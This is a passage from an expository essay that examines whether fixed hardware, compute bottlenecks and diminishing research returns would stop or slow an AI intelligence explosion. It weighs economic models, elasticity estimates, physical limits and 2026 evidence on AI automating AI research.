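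Epoch AI also observes that models recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which scale alone does not explain well. Better training data may explain the improvement. Beren Millidge defends this view in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, arguing that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything compute does not explain. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared how much model designs and training data have contributed since 2019. Their result seems to show that most progress came from data, although they warn against reading it that simply. Better data can improve a model without new chips, but people have to collect or write it, or AI systems have to use compute to generate it.

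Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a new algorithm could still bring a large gain on fixed hardware. A company with 100,000 chips would get the full benefit of another invention like the transformer as soon as it trained a model that used the invention. But part of the steady yearly gain came from using existing inventions at larger scales, and this part would stop if the company got no more chips.

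New algorithms may also be hard to find without more hardware. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. An algorithm that looks mediocre in a small experiment might be excellent at full scale, and a company might never discover this if it has no spare chips to run the larger test.

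### Physical limits on computation

Better software reduces the number of operations a computer needs for a task, but physics limits how many operations it can perform. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *k*_B × *T* × ln 2.

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased, so a brain running on 25 watts could erase at most about 8 × 10^21 bits per second. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid the limit, but ordinary computers erase information constantly.

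Computer chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase one bit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is roughly 240 million times the limit. Each operation involves many bits, so the real room for improvement is smaller, but still large.

Yampolskiy also mentions limits from the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity. Some of these limits are too high to prevent an intelligence explosion. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

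Dettmers thinks practical limits are much closer. He argues that moving data around a chip uses more resources than the arithmetic, and that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, have few large improvements left. He also considers transformers close to the best design for these chips, and expects steady gains in AI performance to require exponentially more resources. A reader replied on his site that he had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, electronic components that can store a value and calculate with it in the same place. Memristors might use less energy, but they would not help an AI that had to work with existing chips.

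Ho and colleagues' equation supports Dettmers's last point as long as software stays the same. With *k* at 0.168, raising ability by one unit requires about 380 times as much training compute. But their data suggest that better software can replace some of that compute. If GPUs stopped improving, developers could still look for better algorithms and data. Dettmers's argument would then rule out large gains only if he is right that transformers leave little room for improvement.

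### The brain's efficiency

Some people expect only modest improvements beyond human intelligence because evolution has already made the brain very efficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that an AI will have used up most of the available improvements by the time it matches a human if the brain is close to the practical limits on energy use, size, speed, circuitry and how much it learns from each experience.

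*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the part about energy. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times the thermodynamic minimum. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky was comparing synapses with on-off switches. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength and adds the result to others, which takes far more energy than changing one bit. Cannell also argued that most of the energy goes into sending signals along the brain's wiring.

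Yudkowsky objected that thousands of ions and other molecules have to move each time a neuron sends a signal, and that Cannell had not explained why a brain would need so many. Cannell may be right that a brain made of cells could not use much less energy, but that would not limit computers made of other materials. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell answers some of these criticisms and says he is arguing against an AI becoming vastly more intelligent within days or hours. Growth over several months could still count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

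Even a brain whose hardware is as energy-efficient as physics allows could be using poor algorithms. The energy a task requires is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. Putting a million names in alphabetical order takes about 500 billion comparisons with a simple method that compares every pair of names, but only about 20 million with a good one. Even on perfectly efficient hardware, the simple method would use about 25,000 times as much energy as the good one.

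Cannell says he does not directly address whether the algorithms a brain learns are well suited to important tasks. So even if he is right about neurons, much better software could still be possible.

### How much compute a mind needs

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing a machine would need to match the human brain. One of his methods started with the number of signals that pass through synapses, which he put at 10^13 to 10^15 per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that a requirement above 10^21 was unlikely.

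By the middle estimate, one H100 chip can perform about as many operations per second as a human brain. If a brain actually performs 10^17 operations per second, matching that speed would take 100 such chips, still a small fraction of what a large AI company owns. The machine would also have to store the equivalent of perhaps 10^14 or more synapse strengths and retrieve them quickly.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the amount of computing a human brain does is a good upper bound on what human-level AI requires, because that amount is enough for the brain and a better algorithm might need less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he revisits an older scenario in which a small team builds an AI that needs very little compute and becomes superintelligent within months or less. He thinks this could happen if someone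 discovers a learning algorithm more like the brain's than those of current language models.

Byrnes discusses the objection that the first human-level AI might barely run even on the world's largest computer cluster. Engineers usually get something to work before they make it efficient, so what a single chip could do with ideal software may not matter much at first. Discovering the algorithm could also require far more computing than running it.

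Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese language model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times Cotra's figure for a human brain from birth to adulthood. The model knows more facts than any person, but a child learns much more from each word. A child might hear 100 million words by adolescence, while language models learn from trillions.

Part of the child's advantage comes from seeing, touching and acting in the world, and part from what evolution has built into the brain, though the human genome's small size limits how much that can be. The difference suggests that current AI systems could learn more from the same data with better algorithms, perhaps without much more computing power. Because the comparison is with a human child, it doesn't show how far an AI could exceed human ability.

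Chess gives a rough idea of how far a machine can surpass a brain with the same number of operations. A 100-megahertz 486 processor performs at most about 100 million instructions per second. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, Kasparov's brain performed about ten million times as many operations per second, yet Stockfish 8 running on the 486 would play about as well as he did. The comparison is unfair to Kasparov, because his brain could also recognise faces and speak several languages, and chess used only part of it. Chess is also a narrow skill with exact rules, and nobody has a similar comparison for designing AI systems.

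## When software improvement feeds on itself, and when hardware stops it

Existing chips could probably run much better software than they do now, but somebody has to discover it. Researchers improve AI partly by thinking and partly by running experiments. If AI systems took over the thinking, more efficient software would let a company run more of them, but the company would still have the same number of chips for experiments.

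This makes step 5 of the hardware argument testable. If extra thinking is of little use without extra experiments, hardware will soon stop a software-only explosion. If thinking can replace experiments, for example by showing which ones are worth running, the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### A model of AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with the equation

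d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*.

*A* is the quality of a company's algorithms, so the left side is the rate at which they improve. The constant *θ* sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects further progress. Each improvement of, say, 10% is easier to find than the last if *φ* is above 1, and harder if it is below 1. *F* is the effective amount of research. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the pace.

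*F* combines research compute *K* with research labour *L*, which is thinking by people or AI systems:

*F* = (*γ* × *K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *γ* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is 0, extra labour without extra compute adds nothing, like extra drivers for a fixed number of lorries. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

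The table shows effective research when the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When the elasticity *σ* is 0.5, a thousand times as much labour only doubles effective research, compared with a roughly 266-fold increase when *σ* is 2. Doubling is also the most that any amount of labour can achieve at 0.5. Effective research has a ceiling whenever *σ* is below 1, but at 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the starting level, and research gets close to it only with an enormous amount of labour.

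Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. Research labour becomes

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*_inf / *c*,

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, and *c* is the amount that one AI researcher needs. A company that can run 10,000 AI researchers can run 20,000 on the same chips once its algorithms are twice as efficient. Better algorithms therefore supply more researchers, who look for better algorithms.

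With hardware fixed, growth in *A* becomes explosive under these conditions:

- If *σ* is below 1, *φ* must be above 1.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, *φ* + (1 − *γ*) × *λ* must be above 1.
- If *σ* is above 1, *φ* + *λ* must be above 1.

These conditions match the rule in the earlier growth model, where ability explodes if *p* + *q* is above 1. The exponent *φ* corresponds to *p*, and the elasticity *σ* determines how much of *λ* counts towards *q*. Suppose *φ* is 0.4, *λ* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.5. Then *p* + *q* is 0.4 if *σ* is below 1, 0.8 if it equals 1, and 1.2 if it is above 1, so there is an explosion only in the last case. If two companies have the same ideas and equally good researchers, one could have an explosion and the other not, because one depends more heavily on experiments.

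Whitfill and Wu consider a *φ* above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. They think a software-only explosion is unlikely if the elasticity is below 1. But their definition requires the growth rate to rise without limit. At an elasticity of 0.83, research could still run ten times as fast for a while, fitting five years of progress into six months if ideas didn't become much harder to find. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

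### What AI companies' spending suggests

Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. In the model, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per worker rises by *σ*%.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. From these they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute and that a software-only explosion is possible.

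Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of their model. Results from a tiny AI model may not hold for a huge one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to their company's largest models. Those models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each operation has become cheaper. When they replaced compute with the number of these large experiments, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At an elasticity of 0, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

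The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct. The first version has better data. But if it were right, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely.

Both estimates depend on a rough guess about research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit is not surprising. The staff numbers include people who don't do research,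 and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The first estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while the first estimate is above it.

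Better data would help only up to a point. All the observations come from companies whose researchers were people, so the data can't show what would happen if a company suddenly had a thousand times as much research labour but the same chips.

### The maximum speed of research

Economists have measured the elasticity between labour and machinery in other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a similar value in AI research would quickly end any software-only explosion. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of about 0.7, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make software progress at most six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates give maximum speeds between 2 and about 100 times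 today's.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. At the same elasticity, the maximum is about 16 times today's speed if compute has a weight of one third, and less than 3 times if it has a weight of two thirds.

Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible, because unlimited numbers of very able AI researchers could find mistakes in an experiment before it ran, stop it as soon as the result was clear, learn more from small experiments and optimise every part of the code. He sees much less room for such gains in a factory that makes washing machines. He also objects that economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

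Those studies measure the number of workers but not their ability, whereas AI systems doing research would become more able as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. If that is right, ability matters a great deal even when the number of chips stays the same, but the sample was very small and the answers were guesses.

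Davidson also argues that a company with fixed hardware can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability if its algorithms become twice as efficient. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer of these than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

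This reply is strong only if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the measured progress came from using existing inventions at larger scales. The number of AI researchers also grew during those years, so extra labour may have made up for the missing experiments. That would support Davidson's view that labour can replace experiments, because extra labour could not have made up for them if the elasticity were close to 0.

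Davidson expects the true elasticity to be between 0.83 and 1. In the table, effective research at these two values differs by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold, and by more than 40 when it has grown a millionfold. He thinks hardware probably would not prevent an explosion from starting but might well end it. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring gains equal to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. His reasons for expecting a high elasticity are mostly about what abundant AI labour could do in principle, and no company has yet had enough of it to test them.

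### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Even unlimited experiments would not produce an explosion if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Benthall examines a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, so feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion, just as in the earlier growth model. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to effort, intelligence grows only linearly.

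He takes prediction as an example. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, by calculating faster, by starting from better assumptions or by using better data. No calculation can be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits its speed. Data have to come from outside, and without data the system has no good reason to change its starting assumptions. These limits matter only if present systems are close to them. A system could also use data it already has to compare many designs and keep the one that learns best, but compute would limit how many it could compare.

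Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives evidence that ideas get harder to find in many fields. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 new drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed far more research effort to keep doubling chip capacity every two years, the pace known as Moore's law. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. An AI would be fishing in the same pond, so he expects it to face diminishing returns too.

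Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that research has diminishing returns and ask how steeply they diminish. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles in capacity when the total research ever done on it doubles. To double software once more, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if the software does the research, it also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

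Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and in the equation software would become infinitely good after about 81 days. With *r* at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress keeps slowing, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

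In Thorstad's example of computer chips, capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so *r* was about 5. Effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over the same 43 years in which chip capacity doubled about 21 times under Moore's law. Eth and Davidson report an *r* of about 5 for AI chips and about 7 for computing hardware in general, though they think both may be too high. Chip research became much less productive by Thorstad's measure while its *r* stayed far above 1. An explosion is therefore possible even when research productivity is falling, if the thing that improves can also do the research.

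Chips did not do the research, however, and much of the extra money went into more expensive experiments instead of more researchers. For software, Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* are:

- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best solution under fixed constraints
- 1.4 for image recognition
- 1.6 for the amount of data that AI systems need when they learn by trial and error
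- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard type

Image recognition is the most relevant to current AI, and its estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting the people who wrote papers, which doesn't account for changes in how good the researchers were.

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to about 1–4, because these figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as better ways to use a model after training. They then lower it to about 0.5–2, because all the measured progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, so their estimate allows for either an explosion or progress that slows down.

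The compute bottleneck could make the requirement much stricter. In Whitfill and Wu's model, *r* equals *λ* / (1 − *φ*), and when the elasticity is exactly 1, the condition for an explosion becomes (1 − *γ*) × *r* > 1. If *γ*, the weight on compute, is two thirds, *r* must be above 3 even before any other correction for fixed hardware. Only the logic-puzzle programs on Epoch AI's list meet that threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that this adjustment cuts effective returns by a factor of about three, to below 1. It proposes experiments to settle the question, including giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring each team's progress.

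### Delays in the loop

An AI company also has to train a new model before it can use most improvements, and training a leading model takes months. If every round of self-improvement needed a two-month training run, there could be only six rounds a year, however quickly the AI researchers thought.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they would fit into eight months. But using more of the gain to train faster leaves less for making the model more capable, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it may be impossible to shorten every run while keeping *r* above 1. They expect training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

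Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one, by writing better instructions for it, giving it new tools or training it a little further. If those methods stopped producing gains, training time would become a more serious limit on progress.

Chips and training time are only two of the possible limits. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a list by the researcher Anders Sandberg that also includes investment, the complexity of software, the speed of light and the need to gather information through real-world experiments. As Thorstad observes, one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast.

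### When AI also designs and builds chips

The hardware argument applies only to software changes, but AI systems could also work on hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, AI designs better chips, which existing factories can make after some changes. In the third, AI and robots build more factories and produce more chips.

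| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^13 times |
| Chip design | Many months to change factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times |

The chances and the room for improvement are Davidson and colleagues' estimates, which leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows gains in effective compute, the amount of computing needed to get the same result with today's software. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this relationship continued, software alone could bring about four more improvements of that size before reaching its limits.

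The slowest loop, in which machines build machines, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends less on new ideas. If a robot workforce can build another of the same size, the two can build two more in the same time. Any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster, unless raw materials run short. Software is less certain to accelerate, since twice as many researchers may find far fewer than twice as many good ideas.

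Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that the first two loops together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three would. So even if the hardware argument is right that software alone won't cause an explosion, hardware limits may only delay one until AI can improve its own hardware. That explosion would be slower, and easier to notice because people would see new factories being built.

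### Spare hardware

How abruptly AI would improve also depends on how much hardware exists when the crucial software arrives. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discuss a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap processors will exceed the power of the human brain within several decades, and that software for human-level AI will follow within another two decades. They consider what happens if software takes longer than hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg summarises their conclusion that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

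Suppose a human-level program needs a computer that costs a billion dollars. If programmers discover the program as soon as such a computer exists, the computer's owner can run one copy. To run more, the owner has to buy more computers or wait for cheaper ones. If the discovery comes 20 years later and the price of computing has halved every two years, a billion dollars will buy enough computing to run about a thousand copies on the first day.

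AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses "hardware overhang" to mean a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed. The longer the software takes, the larger this surplus of hardware can become.

AI companies now use their chips heavily, so they have few idle ones on which to run better software. But training a model takes much more computing than running one copy, so when training ends, the chips it used can run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the largest training runs in early 2025 at close to 10^26 FLOP. Doing this in three months takes a cluster that performs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If one AI researcher needed 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain, the same cluster could run about 13,000 of them, though the number could be much higher or lower because we don't know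 how much computing a real AI system would need.

These copies would use chips that the company also needs for experiments, so spare hardware does not remove the compute bottleneck. But it does make the first increase in research labour sudden. The hardware argument is strongest if the first AI researcher needs nearly all the available chips, and much weaker if those chips can run thousands of copies.

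### Hardware as a limit on deployment

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives hardware a different role. He first defines a number *R* that works much like the multiplication factor in Fermi's nuclear pile:

*R* = *χ* × *a* / *h*.

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and *χ* is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate *h* is how much the same improvement lowers productivity by using up easy ideas. If an improvement could raise productivity by 6%, half of that gain reached the next system, and the loss of easy ideas cut productivity by 2%, *R* would be 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.02, or 1.5. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

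In the basic model, more money, researchers or chips make progress faster but don't change *R*, so the speed of progress doesn't show whether it is feeding on itself. The delay between an improvement and its use in the next system limits how fast gains can compound. If *R* is 2 and this delay is six months, the effect of a small gain can't double more than once every six months, however much research the company does.

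Hardware is a separate limit, because software may make a more capable system possible before there are enough chips and electricity to run it. In Burtsev's example, the higher of two levels of ability needs 100 times as much computing power as the lower one, and the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. In his scenario, software alone would take about 12 years to get from the lower level to the higher.

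If the world has eight times the computing power that the lower level needs when the software for that level is ready, hardware never delays progress to the higher level. If it has only twice what the lower level needs, Burtsev's equations imply that a lack of hardware would delay the higher level by almost four years after its software is ready. With three quarters of what the lower level needs, even that level would arrive about a year late.

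A fast explosion would need far more spare hardware. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from the lower level to the higher in less than six months. The supply of computing would grow by only about 12% in that time, so the world would need to start with almost 90 times as much as the lower level requires. This assumes, for illustration, that the higher level requires 100 times as much computing as the lower. A large improvement in efficiency could make that factor much smaller, and hardware would then matter less.

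In this example, hardware limits what people can use but does not slow the discovery of better software. Whitfill and Wu treat experiments as part of discovery, so in their model a shortage of chips can stop software from improving. Burtsev acknowledges that compute can also affect the feedback by making research more productive or shortening each cycle. In practice, a chip shortage could limit both the use and the discovery of better software.

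### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems already contribute to their own development. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of large language models by 1%. This completes the loop that animal brains lacked, but the gain is very small. AlphaEvolve would have to find 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

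Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. But the company had not seen a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

This is what we would expect from Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over at least half the work. The share that AI leads can therefore rise quickly for some time before the pace changes much. But if that share reached 90%, research could go ten times as fast, given enough compute for the experiments.

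Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger. Burtsev notes that they independently derived a threshold much like his own. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, from the same month, he saw the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

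These findings are compatible, because AI can do a growing share of research while the hardest tasks improve little, and those tasks may slow the rest of the research. The findings count against the view that a runaway explosion was already under way in September 2026. They are weaker evidence about whether one will start, because in Burtsev's model progress looks ordinary when *R* first rises above 1. Tests of AI research ability don't settle this either, since they measure how well a system does a task but not how much its work improves the next system.
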